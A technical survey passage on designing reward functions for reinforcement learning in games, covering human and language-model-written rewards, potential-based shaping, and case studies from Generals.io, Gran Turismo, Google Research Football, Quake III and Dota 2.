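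The harm appeared to grow with the complexity of the game, but the Mario students also had less chance to correct their mistakes. A test run in Mario took up to half a minute and covered 7,500 games, compared with a few seconds and 100,000 games in Pursuit. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that the time limit was the main cause of the failures. The other two methods failed about as often in Mario, where 10 of 16 abstractions and 13 of 16 similarity functions did no better than the plain learner, so the students' difficulty was not specific to writing rewards.

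The Mario expert succeeded with two simple ideas, that moving right is better than moving left and that Mario should keep away from enemies and obstacles. However, the expert's agents trained for 200,000 games and were first tested after 10,000, when the students' training would already have ended. The study had one expert per game and set no time limit for any of them, so it can't separate the effect of expertise from that of time.

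The experts gained little from revising their reward functions. The Mario expert's best function was the first or second one tried, and later ones got worse. The Pursuit expert tried about a dozen, and the first was the best. That function gave bonuses and penalties of only 10⁻²², compared with a reward of 1 for catching the prey. If the table of value estimates starts at zero, a bonus that small can break ties between untried actions, but an agent could never collect enough of them to match the reward for a catch.

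The students' impressions were a poor guide to what worked. They rated shaping's suitability 7.1 out of 10 in Pursuit and 4.7 in Mario, which matches the results. But they rated similarity functions 8.3 in Mario, where those functions failed most often.

All the agents stored their Q-values in tables, and the plain Mario learner already relied on a compact description of the game that earlier researchers had designed. A neural network generalises between states, so it could spread both the benefit of a good reward and the damage from a bad one to more states. The study doesn't show which effect would be larger.

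### A good function for one learner may be bad for another

Designers usually refine a reward function by training an agent, looking at the result and changing the code. Booth, Knox and colleagues (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023) asked 24 practitioners about their most recent reward function. Of these, 22 had used trial and error, and seven had changed the function after seeing the agent exploit a loophole. Booth and colleagues wanted to know whether trial and error produces functions that work only with the learning algorithm the designer used.

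The study used a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. After drinking, it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 on each step. A game lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 functions, after excluding some that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each function and ranked the functions by the task metric summed over all of training, so slow learning lowered a function's rank. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again.

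The study used 107 reward functions, written by experts in a later part of the study, to compare Q-learning, PPO, A2C (another policy-gradient method) and DDQN (a variant of DQN).

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, the probability that both rankings put two randomly chosen functions in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

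| What changed | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO or A2C | 0.25 | 63% |
| Any other pair of algorithms | −0.08 to 0.13 | 46% to 57% |

Of two functions, the one that did better in one setting therefore did better in another only slightly more than half the time.

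One function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 new training runs per setting, agents with γ = 0.8 were fed on about 47 of the 200 steps, averaged over training, compared with 6 for agents with γ = 0.99. This is likely because the Q-values have further to move when γ is higher. A reward of −1 on every step gives a return of −5 with γ = 0.8 and −100 with γ = 0.99, so a table that starts near zero needs far more updates to settle with γ = 0.99.

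Some of the disagreement between rankings is probably noise. With one expert's function, for example, DDQN agents were fed on 46 steps per game and A2C agents on almost none. When Booth and colleagues trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the averages were 28 and 3, so the difference was real but the first ten runs had exaggerated it. The study didn't rank any setting twice as a control, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement would remain without this noise.

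The functions that performed best across settings used no shaping. At γ = 0.99, the top function gave 0.5 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and −0.05 otherwise. Because every game has the same length, this is the task metric on a different scale. In the new runs, it also beat the function that had ranked first at γ = 0.8, with 54 fed steps per game against 44, and matched the one that had ranked first at γ = 0.5. The unscaled task metric was the best of the 107 functions for both PPO and A2C. At the higher learning rate, however, a shaped function beat the rescaled metric by 38 steps to 27.

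### Scoring states when the agent adds up rewards

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts an hour to train the best agent they could on the same game. All had research experience with reinforcement learning or had passed an in-depth course, and 17 were PhD students. They chose the four numbers, the algorithm and its settings, and could earn a bonus if their agent finished in the top ten. The algorithms could learn from the task metric alone, but 29 of the 30 shaped the reward. They tried about four reward functions each on average.

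Booth and colleagues checked whether each function specified the task correctly by calculating the best policy for it and measuring that policy's score on the task metric. Of the 30 functions, 25 were correct when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were correct when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16 experts had specified the wrong task for at least one layout, even though the grid had only 16 or 36 squares.

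The main cause was a habit that 25 of the experts showed. They ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a number to match, without working out what the agent would collect over a whole game. One expert chose these rewards:

| | Not thirsty | Thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Hungry | 0.3 | −1 |

In the worst layout on the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water. Even if the agent reaches the food before it becomes thirsty, it earns only about 2.7 on the way and 9 while eating, then loses about 9 walking back thirsty. This averages less than 0.1 per step. Staying at the water to drink earns at least 0.17 per step, so the best policy is never to eat.

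Another expert's function was correct for adjacent corners but not for opposite ones, so a test on the easier adjacent layout would have missed the mistake. The expert had pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a function that gave 0.5 for that state. Only about 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate.

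A number that measures how good a state is can serve as a potential. The experts mistakenly used such numbers as rewards, which the agent collects again on every step it stays in the state. If they had added the same four numbers to the task metric through potential-based shaping, the best policy would not have changed. People who train agents with praise and blame tend to do something similar.

The experts also tended to overfit their reward functions to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that was correct for at least the easy layout, 15 had rejected a function that did clearly better with DDQN, PPO or A2C. This is a broad definition of overfitting, since an expert met it if even one rejected function did clearly better with any one of the three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues compared averages over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24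 experts had overfitted.

Just over half the experts got the reward wrong for Hungry Thirsty, which is played on a tiny grid, while only one of the 16 students wrote a function that failed in Pursuit, which has a much larger grid. The size of a game is therefore a poor guide to how hard its reward is to write. Whether the game's aims conflict may matter more. Pursuit has one obvious measure of progress, the distance to the prey, and reducing it is nearly always right. In Hungry Thirsty and Mario, the designer has to balance conflicting aims, such as finding food and staying near water. However, the two studies used different tests. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how well agents played, and a function with the wrong best policy may still produce a decent agent in limited training.

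### Language models as authors

A language model can write a reward function from a description of the task. Eureka, a 2023 system, does this in a loop. The model takes the task description and the environment's code and writes several reward functions. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each, and the task metric shows which agent did best. The model then receives that agent's reward function, with data on how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes a new set.

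Eureka's reward functions beat human-written ones in 24 of 29 tasks, according to the *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025). These tasks involved controlling simulated robots, and most later work has stayed in that area. *RF-Agent* (2026), for example, arranges the attempted reward functions in a search tree and reports better results on control tasks than earlier language-model methods. A remaining weakness, according to *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), is that the language model receives the training results but has to infer which incentive caused a failure.

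The human-written function in such comparisons is often the one that comes with the benchmark. *RDA* (2026) uses the standard rewards of two robot benchmarks, ManiSkill and HumanoidBench, as examples of expert design. The experts who wrote them may not have designed them for the learning algorithm in the experiment, whereas the loop tests every one of the language model's candidates with that algorithm. Rankings of reward functions can change so much between algorithms that this testing could give the language model an advantage even if its functions are no better in general.

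In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) compared generated rewards with a stronger human baseline, the reward used to train GT Sophy, a racing agent that has beaten top human players. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined that reward over a long period. It rewards progress and overtaking, and penalizes collisions, leaving the track and jerky steering. The generated rewards used the learning settings already chosen for GT Sophy, so here any advantage from tuning went to the human-written reward.

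The language model GPT-4o received a list of the game's variables and an instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, it wrote ten functions, and the system trained agents on five of them. Another model, GPT-4.1, compared the agents in pairs using video and driving data. A researcher then commented on the winner, and GPT-4o used the comments in the next round. Finally, the system trained new agents on the winning function from the last round, for as long as GT Sophy was trained.

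The task metric was the agent's average finishing position in four-lap races, which it started in last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent counted as finishing last if it spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. Ma and colleagues ran the whole process ten times and tested two simpler versions.

| Version | Functions trained per round | Runs within the driving limits | Runs that beat GT Sophy |
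|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One function per round | 1 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Comments from a language model, not a person | 5 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Generated rewards can therefore compete with an excellent human-written one in a complex game, though most runs fell short of it. Much stronger models than GPT-4o now exist, so its success rate is weak evidence of what a current model would achieve.

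In seven of the ten runs without a person's comments, the final agents also made familiar mistakes, colliding too much or spending too long off the track. Ma and colleagues included time off the track in the metric because some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts.

An earlier experiment used Pokémon Showdown, a game in which each player has six creatures and tries to knock out all of the opponent's. Zhang, Parashar and Saha, in *A Simple Framework for Intrinsic Reward-Shaping for RL using LLM Feedback*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write the rewards. In simplified form, one of them was:

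```
def reward(old, new):
    knockouts = fainted_opponents(new) - fainted_opponents(old)
    damage = opponent_health(old) - opponent_health(new)
    return knockouts + damage / 1000
```

This function is close to potential-based shaping, because it rewards changes in a score and takes the reward back if the opponent heals. But it leaves out the discount factor, and the score doesn't return to zero when the game ends. An agent that knocks out five creatures and then loses keeps at least 5 points, while a winner gets at least 6. The function also leaves out the health of the agent's own team, so it gives no direct reward for protecting that team.

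After 10,000 games, agents with generated rewards won 74% to 92% of their games against agents that used the same algorithm without those rewards. But the agents with generated rewards only played about as well as a program that attacks at random, and they did poorly against one that always picks the most damaging attack. That program could calculate damage, while the agents had no direct information about it. Zhang and colleagues call the gains inconclusive, and they didn't test a human-written reward.

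GPT-3.5 also wrote a function for Mountain Car that gave 0.1 for accelerating left in the valley, whichever way the car was already moving. An agent can collect this bonus repeatedly too, but it did no obvious harm because the task's own penalty of 1 per step is ten times larger. The agent with the bonus learned faster than one without it.

### Better functions or more attempts

A system that tests many reward functions can find one that outperforms a human-written function, even if the system is no better than the human at writing them. Suppose only one generated function in 20 is better than the human's. A system that tries four has a 19% chance of finding at least one better function, and a system that tries 20 has a 64% chance, provided its tests correctly identify which functions are better.

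The Gran Turismo results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The full system trained 20 functions per run and beat GT Sophy in three of ten runs. The version with one function per round trained four per run and beat it in one of ten. If the two versions were equally good, the full system would get at least three of the four successes 29% of the time by chance.

GPT-4o mostly wrote the same components as GT Sophy's designers, such as progress, collisions, leaving the track and overtaking. Ma and colleagues took one generated function whose agent had beaten GT Sophy and adjusted the weights of the other generated functions to match it as closely as possible, which brought the average correlation to nearly 1. So the generated functions differed mainly in how they weighted each component, and much of the search consisted of trying different weights. The match with GT Sophy's own reward was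 weaker even after this adjustment, so the model had not simply reproduced the human design. Similarity to that design was only weakly correlated with how well an agent raced (−0.18).

Trying many weights takes a long time in a large game. Training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one A100, a powerful graphics processor, and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each trial function got a fifth of that training, so a full run needed roughly 40 days of processor time before the final agent was trained. Ma and colleagues tried to reduce this by discarding unpromising functions before training, but their filter needed about 100 comparisons between agents to be reliable, and a run produced at most 40.

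A fair comparison of reward functions written by people and by language models would give both the same number of training runs. The Gran Turismo study doesn't do this, and GT Sophy's designers also had a long time to experiment. But the study does show that more attempts can't replace good judgement about the results. Four trained functions were enough to produce an acceptable driver in eight runs out of ten with a person's comments, while 20 did so in only three out of ten with a language model's.

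## Generals.io trained with and without hand-written reward

One group of researchers has trained agents for Generals.io, an online strategy game with several thousand active players, both with and without a hand-written reward. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) used potential-based shaping, a form of hand-written reward, and their agent reached the top 25 players. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) rewarded their agent only for winning, and it beat the best human players. Two of the three experiments that isolate the reward's effect, including the most recent, suggest that hand-written reward helps, even though the stronger agent was trained without it.

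### The game

Two players fight on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, about a fifth of which are impassable mountains. Each player starts with a single square, the general, and wins by capturing the opponent's general. Both players move at the same time, every half second. A move sends either half the units on a square or all but one of them to a neighbouring square. When opposing units meet, they cancel one for one, and the larger side keeps the square with its remaining units.

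A general produces one unit every other turn. Every 50 turns, each ordinary square a player owns also gains a unit, so owning more land produces more units. Players can also capture neutral castles, which produce units as fast as a general but start with 40 to 50 defenders. Fog hides everything except a player's own squares and those next to them, though a scoreboard shows both players' total land and army.

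Generals.io therefore has all four properties that make feedback hard to write: information is hidden, opponents adapt, players often have hundreds of legal moves, and games are long. The 10,000 ranked games that Straka and colleagues replayed to check their simulator lasted about 390 turns on average.

### Shaping as a cure for recklessness

The 2025 agent first learned to imitate human moves from 16,320 games, each with at least one highly rated player. It then improved through self-play with PPO. When the only reward was for winning, self-play soon produced an agent that did little except gather its army and attack. Straka (2026) recalls in an online account of the project, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, that this style took the agent from roughly the top 150 players to the top 100. Players who knew how to defend and build a lasting advantage could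 still beat it.

Straka and Schmid responded with a potential that measures material advantage:

Φ = 0.3 φ_land + 0.3 φ_army + 0.4 φ_castle

Each φ compares the two players' totals on a logarithmic scale from −1 to 1. It is zero when they are level, and having twice the opponent's army scores as far above zero as having half scores below it. The agent trained with this potential expanded its territory far more effectively than the unshaped agent. It also sometimes captured castles, which the unshaped agent never did, and it won 71.9% of 2,000 games between the two.

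Elo ratings, which come from chess, put results like this on a common scale. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, that player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 200 predicts 76%. Only differences matter, and only among players rated in the same pool.

By this formula, 71.9% corresponds to a lead of 163 Elo. But the two agents were much closer when they played the agent that only imitated humans. The shaped agent beat it in 73.6% of games and the unshaped agent in 68.8%, a difference of about 41 Elo. This is possibly because the shaped agent was especially good at punishing reckless attacks, which the unshaped agent made all the time. There was a similar pattern in the next step of the 2025 project, where training against a pool of three earlier agents produced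 an agent that won 70.2% of its games against the shaped agent but did no better than the shaped agent against the imitation agent.

The 2,000 games measure the difference between these two agents precisely, but Straka and Schmid compared only one agent of each kind, and another training run might have turned out differently. It is somewhat reassuring that, by Straka's account, agents trained with other weights on land, army and castles all beat the unshaped agent comfortably. Their styles differed: one expanded harder, another hoarded its army, and a third went for castles. All these potentials leave the optimal policies unchanged, but none of the agents was close to optimal, so the choice of weights still determined how they played.

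In Generals.io, the true reward led the agent to a mediocre strategy and kept it there, as a distance reward did in the mazes that Trott and colleagues studied. Attacking won often enough that each update reinforced it, and Straka thinks the agent had too little training to discover slower but better strategies. Shaping encouraged the agent to try those strategies.

### Superhuman play without shaping

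The 2026 agent started from a random network and played only against its current self. Its reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 if the game was unfinished after 2,048 turns. OpenAI's agent for the strategy game Dota 2 had relied on dense hand-designed rewards instead. The discount factor for the 2026 agent was 1, as it had been in 2025, so a late win was worth as much as an early one. According to Straka, a lower discount factor makes a losing agent stall to postpone its penalty and a winning agent take unnecessary risks to finish sooner.

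After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent played on the public ladder for two months, from April to June 2026. It finished first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with this period. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games, and 70% of its rated games against players rated 100 or more, which only the very best reach. It beat the two strongest human players 189 to 67 and 32 to 18, counting some games played after the two months. It lost one of its 23 games against the 2025 agent, because of a connection failure.

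So a hand-written reward isn't necessary for superhuman play in this game. The agent did need other help, though, because players who move at random on a full-size board hardly ever capture a general. Almost every early self-play game would be a draw, and neither copy would learn from it. The 2025 agent had avoided this problem by imitating people first.

Straka and colleagues instead began with the generals close together and moved them apart in five stages:

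| Stage | Steps between the generals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2–6 |
| 2 | 4–8 |
| 3 | 6–13 |
| 4 | 11–17 |
| 5 (full game) | 17–28 |

The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that played at random. In the earlier corridor example, shortening the distance from 20 steps to 4 cuts the average random search from 400 steps to 16. The saving in Generals.io is probably larger, since an attacker must also arrive with enough units.

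This curriculum serves one of the main purposes of a shaping reward, making the first success achievable, but requires much less knowledge of the game. The designer has to know that a nearby general is easier to capture, but doesn't have to put a value on land or armies. At every stage the reward is for winning, and the last stage is the full game, so if the agent learns to rush while the generals are close, it will lose games later because of that habit. The method depends on a simulator that lets the designer choose the starting positions, and it doesn't directly help identify which of several hundred moves decided a long game.

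### What else changed between the two agents

The reward is only one of many differences between the 2025 and 2026 agents.

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Win or loss, plus shaping | Win or loss |
| Starting policy | Imitation of human games | Random |
| Source of early wins | Skill learned from people | Generals placed close together |
| Training opponents | Three earlier agents | Its current self |
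| Network | Convolutional, with only the output layers trained in self-play | Transformer, trained throughout |
| Computing | 36 hours on one H100 processor | 7 days on four H200 processors |
| Samples collected in self-play | 143 million | About 80 billion |

Any of these changes could have made the 2026 agent stronger. The comparison shows that one combination of methods reached superhuman play without shaping, but not that shaping held the 2025 agent back or would have made the 2026 agent weaker. The 2026 agent also still relied on some hand design, since its designers chose what it should remember about hidden parts of the map, such as where it last saw enemy units.

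Straka attributes most of the difference to the amount of play. The 2025 simulator ran at about 3,500 turns per second, which is why the earlier work used both human games and shaping. The new one can simulate 42.8 million turns per second on a single graphics processor if the players move at random. Training is far slower because the network has to choose the moves and learn from them, but the new agent still saw several hundred times as many positions as the earlier one. On this view, shaping helped the earlier agent learn more from limited experience and became unnecessary once experience was plentiful.

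### The same agent with and without shaping

Straka and colleagues tested shaping directly in eight training runs that differed only in their reward. They used a smaller network than the final agent's and a board of 18 by 18 squares, and all eight runs included the curriculum. Four runs received only the reward for winning or losing. The other four also received potential-based shaping, with the potential

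Φ = 0.3 clip( ln(a/a′) / ln 1.6 ) + 0.3 clip( ln(l/l′) / ln 1.3 )

Here a and l are the agent's army and land, a′ and l′ are the opponent's, and "clip" replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. Suppose the agent leads by 130 units to 100 and by 55 squares to 50. Its potential is then

0.3 × (ln 1.3 / ln 1.6) + 0.3 × (ln 1.1 / ln 1.3) ≈ 0.17 + 0.11 = 0.28

With a discount factor of 1, the shaping reward for a move is the change in potential. Taking one more empty square raises the potential by about 0.02, so the agent immediately receives 0.02. The potential is zero once the game ends, so from this position a win brings a total reward of 0.72 and a loss −1.28. The difference is still 2, the same as without shaping. A discount factor of 1 also avoids a problem that Müller and Kudenko found with lower values, where small steps forward earn a penalty.

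Capturing a castle can make this signal misleading in the short term. If the agent in the example spends 45 units to capture one, its army falls to 85 and its potential to about 0.03, so the move earns −0.25, a penalty twelve times the size of the reward for an empty square. Yet capturing the castle may be an excellent move, because it will produce 45 units over the next 90 turns and continue after that. Unlike the 2025 potential, this one has no separate term for castles.

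Clipping removes the immediate feedback on army or land when either player has a large lead in it. Once the agent has 1.6 times the opponent's army, further units add nothing to the potential, so an agent with 300 units against the opponent's 100 could lose 100 of its own in a careless attack without any penalty from shaping. For land, the limit is a ratio of 1.3. An agent that is far behind gets no shaping reward for recovering from 40 units to 60 against an opponent's 100, because the army term stays at −1 until the agent has more than 62.5. The agent can still see both totals on the scoreboard, and the reward for winning is unchanged.

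Clipping also keeps the potential between −0.6 and 0.6, so an agent at the maximum potential still gains 0.4 by winning. The weights of the 2025 potential add up to 1, so an agent with the largest possible lead gains nothing more by winning, although losing from there reduces its reward by 2.

Neither potential accounts for where the armies are. An agent with 130 units to its opponent's 100 and 55 squares to 50 has a potential of 0.28 even if an enemy force is standing next to its undefended general.

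Straka and colleagues used the same four random seeds, which determine a run's starting network and chance events, for both rewards, so each shaped run can be compared with an unshaped run that has the same seed. They saved agents at regular intervals and had every pair play 256 games. An iteration is one round of play and learning, and covers about 262,000 turns.

| Iterations | Average lead of the shaped runs | The four pairs |
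|---|---|---|
| First 1,500 | Behind | – |
| 5,000 and 6,000 | 149 Elo | Shaped run ahead in all four |
| 10,000 | 93 Elo | −1, +2, +152 and +219 Elo |

The shaped runs were ahead in every pair from 2,500 to 6,000 iterations. They won 75% of direct games against unshaped runs when both had trained for 5,000 iterations, and 65% at 10,000. The shaped runs may have started slowly because of the curriculum. When the generals are only a few steps apart, the agent needs to find and capture the other general quickly, and a reward for land and army may distract it.

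The average at 10,000 iterations is uncertain because the pairs differ so much. A standard 95% confidence interval for four pairs runs from about −80 to +270 Elo, so we can't tell from these results whether shaping still helped by then. The ratings also come entirely from games between closely related agents. In the 2025 project, shaping looked much more valuable in such games than in games against the imitator.

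Straka and colleagues reported the opposite result in the first version of their paper, from June 2026. Averaged over three runs for each reward, shaping made training unstable in its later stages, while training on wins and losses alone converged cleanly. They attributed the instability to a bias towards positions with a lot of material, which need not lead to a win. Straka's online account gives the same result and a similar explanation. The later experiment doesn't support it, at least up to 10,000 iterations. With so few runs and such large differences between seeds, either chance or changes to the experiment could explain the reversal.

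The final agent trained on more than ten times as much play as any of the eight runs, and Straka and colleagues suggest that the advantage of shaping would have vanished by then. The decline from 149 to 93 Elo and the two pairs that were already level both fit this idea. In theory, shaping should also help less as PPO's estimates of each position improve. But the other two shaped runs still had large leads, and an unshaped agent that has settled into a worse strategy may not escape it just by training longer.

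The suggestion remains a hypothesis, because Straka and colleagues didn't train a shaped agent at full scale. One such run would take about 672 hours of processor time, compared with 382 hours for all eight runs in the experiment.

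## Hand-written rewards in other complex games

Eight projects in seven other complex games give a broader picture than Generals.io alone. In four of them, agents with extra reward performed better by the end of training. One project showed only that extra reward sped up early learning. In another, one bonus could lower final performance, but the agent needed a different one. The remaining two don't show whether extra reward helped. Only the Pokémon Red work dates from 2025 or later, so the others show what extra reward did with the algorithms and budgets of their time.

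| Game | What earned extra reward | Source of the weights | Trained without it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football simulator (2019) | Bringing the ball closer to the opponent's goal | Designers | Yes | Large gains with two algorithms, little with a third |
| Quake III, capture the flag (2018) | Events such as taking a flag | The game's own points, or evolution | Yes | No learning without it, and evolved weights did best |
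| StarCraft II (2018) | A handcrafted reward | Designers | Yes | Gain against a strong opponent only |
| NetHack (2023) | Events that a language model preferred | Learned from the model's choices | Yes | Higher game score |
| Dota 2 (2019) | Twenty kinds of event | Designers, at the start of the project | Only in a small run | Much faster early learning |
| Pokémon Red (2025) | Story events, exploring, healing and gaining levels | Designers | One reward at a time | One reward essential, one sometimes harmful |
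| StarCraft II (2017) | Increases in the game's score | The game's makers | Yes | No agent ever won |
| Minecraft (2023) | Twelve steps towards a diamond | Designers, all equal | No | The agent found diamonds |

### A football bonus that can't be farmed

The cleanest comparison is in *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019). The simulator runs 11-a-side games of 3,000 steps against a built-in program with adjustable strength. The plain reward is 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. The checkpoint reward adds 0.1 the first time the agent's team has the ball in each of ten zones around the opponent's goal. When the team scores, it receives any of these bonuses it hasn't yet collected.

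An agent can collect each zone's reward only once per game, so it can't earn more by running in and out of the zone. The ten zone rewards together equal the reward for one goal. When the team scores, the agent also receives any zone rewards it hasn't collected. The total bonus is therefore the same in every game in which the team scores, and apart from discounting, the agent gains nothing by visiting more zones before it shoots.

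Kurach and colleagues tested PPO, IMPALA (a policy-gradient method that collects games on many machines at once) and a version of DQN. They tuned the settings separately for each reward and trained five agents in each condition. The table gives the average goal difference per game, first with the plain reward and then with checkpoints.

| Algorithm and training steps | Easy opponent | Medium opponent | Hard opponent |
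|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 50 million | 0.1 → 8.7 | −0.8 → 1.1 | −1.4 → −0.8 |
| IMPALA, 500 million | 5.1 → 12.8 | −0.4 → 5.5 | −0.5 → 3.2 |
| DQN, 500 million | 8.2 → 7.1 | 2.0 → 2.2 | 0.3 → 1.2 |

The DQN agents showed a clear gain only against the hard opponent. Their small loss against the easy one was about the size of the usual difference between two runs. DQN stores past games and trains on them repeatedly, which may have helped it learn more from each rare goal.

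An early test would have given the wrong answer for IMPALA. After 20 million steps, the agents with checkpoints were about a goal per game behind those without, at every level of difficulty. This may have been due to their settings rather than the reward. The checkpoint agents had a bonus for varied behaviour about 170 times as large as the other agents' bonus, chosen because it worked best after 500 million steps. The experiment therefore compares each reward under its own best settings. That is the comparison a designer needs, but the settings may account for some of the difference.

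The simulator also includes short drills, such as scoring into an empty goal. PPO and IMPALA learned the easiest drills within a million steps with either reward. Checkpoints made a large difference only in the full game, contrary to the common view about simple and complex tasks. Researchers still use checkpoints. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adds the same ten bonuses of 0.1 to the reward for goals in a drill with one attacker, a goalkeeper and five defenders.

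### Fixed and evolved points in Quake

In capture the flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play this game while seeing only the pixels on their screen.

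Agents rewarded only for the result of each game learned nothing. The same agents learned when they were rewarded with the game's own points, but their skill levelled off below that of strong human players. An agent earned 6 points for capturing the flag, 5 for a teammate's capture, 2 for tagging an opponent who held the flag, and 1 for tagging any other opponent or for picking up or returning a flag. It lost nothing when the other team captured its flag, so it had no direct incentive to defend.

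The Quake experiment was a harsh test of win-or-loss rewards. An agent made 4,500 decisions per game with a discount factor of 0.99, so a win was worth about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ at the start of the game. Even seven seconds before the end, it was worth only about 0.35. By contrast, the agent that Straka and colleagues trained on wins and losses in Generals.io had a discount factor of 1. A higher discount factor might not have prevented the Quake agents' failure, but without testing one, it's unclear how much of that failure came from the sparse reward.

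Jaderberg and colleagues' main agents each had their own reward weights for 13 kinds of event. The designers decided whether each event was good or bad, and an evolutionary process adjusted how much it counted. The process used a population of 30 agents that played with and against each other. From time to time, an agent that was clearly weaker than another copied the stronger one's network, reward weights and learning settings. Each copied weight or setting then had a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%. The agents therefore learned from frequent events, but only their estimated chance of winning determined which weights were copied.

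Two experiments isolate the effect of evolving the weights. Both used a population and evolved learning settings, but one kept the points fixed. Jaderberg and colleagues measured how many flags two copies of each agent could fetch without opponents, on maps the agents had never seen.

| Training | Flags per game |
|---|---|
| Fixed points, self-play | 9 |
| Fixed points, population | 14 |
| Evolved weights, population | 23 |
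| Evolved weights, population, improved network | 37 |

Evolving the weights raised the total from 14 to 23, and a network that worked on two time scales raised it to 37. Fetching flags without opponents tests navigation and teamwork but not fighting. In full games, though, agents with the two-time-scale network played much better than strong human players, and pairs of these agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people.

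The designers' list of events made learning possible, but the game makers' values for those events were far from the best ones for training. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each of the 30 agents trained for about 450,000 games.

### Twenty rewards in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes compete to destroy a building in each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's agent made around 20,000 decisions per game, each with thousands of possible actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how this agent, OpenAI Five, trained for ten months and then beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019.

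The reward covered winning and twenty other kinds of event, including these:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gained it |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gained it |
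| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who made the kill |

The penalty for killing an enemy offsets part of the reward for the large amount of gold and experience that a kill brings, which keeps the total to a sensible size. The team chose the weights once, using its members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. It modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that method's guarantee doesn't apply because, for example, a hero keeps the reward for gold after losing the gold.

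Three corrections dealt with problems that a simple list of bonuses would have caused. The first subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward. If both teams collect gold at the same rate, those rewards cancel out, so two copies in self-play can't both gain from a long, peaceful game.

Second, heroes become much stronger as a game goes on, so rewards for late events would have dominated the total. Every reward except the one for winning was therefore multiplied by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play. After 30 minutes, destroying a barracks earned 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3, while a win still earned 5.

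The third correction concerned sharing among teammates. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero received

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ, which Berner and colleagues call team spirit, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0, that hero keeps it all. With τ = 0.5, the hero gets 0.6 and each teammate 0.1, and with τ = 1 all five get 0.2. Full sharing matches the real goal, but it also rewards heroes for things they had no part in. In small experiments, agents with τ = 0 learned fastest at the very beginning, and agents with τ = 0.5 soon overtook them.

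OpenAI trained an agent without the extra rewards only in a small run. It measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scored 0 and a simple scripted program scored about 100. A lead of 8.3 points meant winning about 80% of games. The agent trained only on wins and losses reached 155, which surprised the team, but it needed far more play than agents trained with the full reward. It was weak early in each game, though it learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

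The version that beat the champions had a rating of 254, so the small run is weak evidence about whether an agent without extra reward could have reached that level. The two agents in the comparison also had different discount factors. The usual one reduced a reward's weight to about 37% over three minutes, so at the start of a 45-minute game, the result would have had almost no weight. For the agent without extra reward, the same reduction took an hour. This may be one reason it learned from wins and losses while the Quake agents didn't.

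At one stage, all five heroes kept moving together along one of the three main paths, or lanes, and gave up the resources in the other two. The designers responded by assigning heroes to lanes and subtracting 0.15 from the reward for each second a hero spent in the wrong one. A later experiment on early training found that this rule had brought little benefit.

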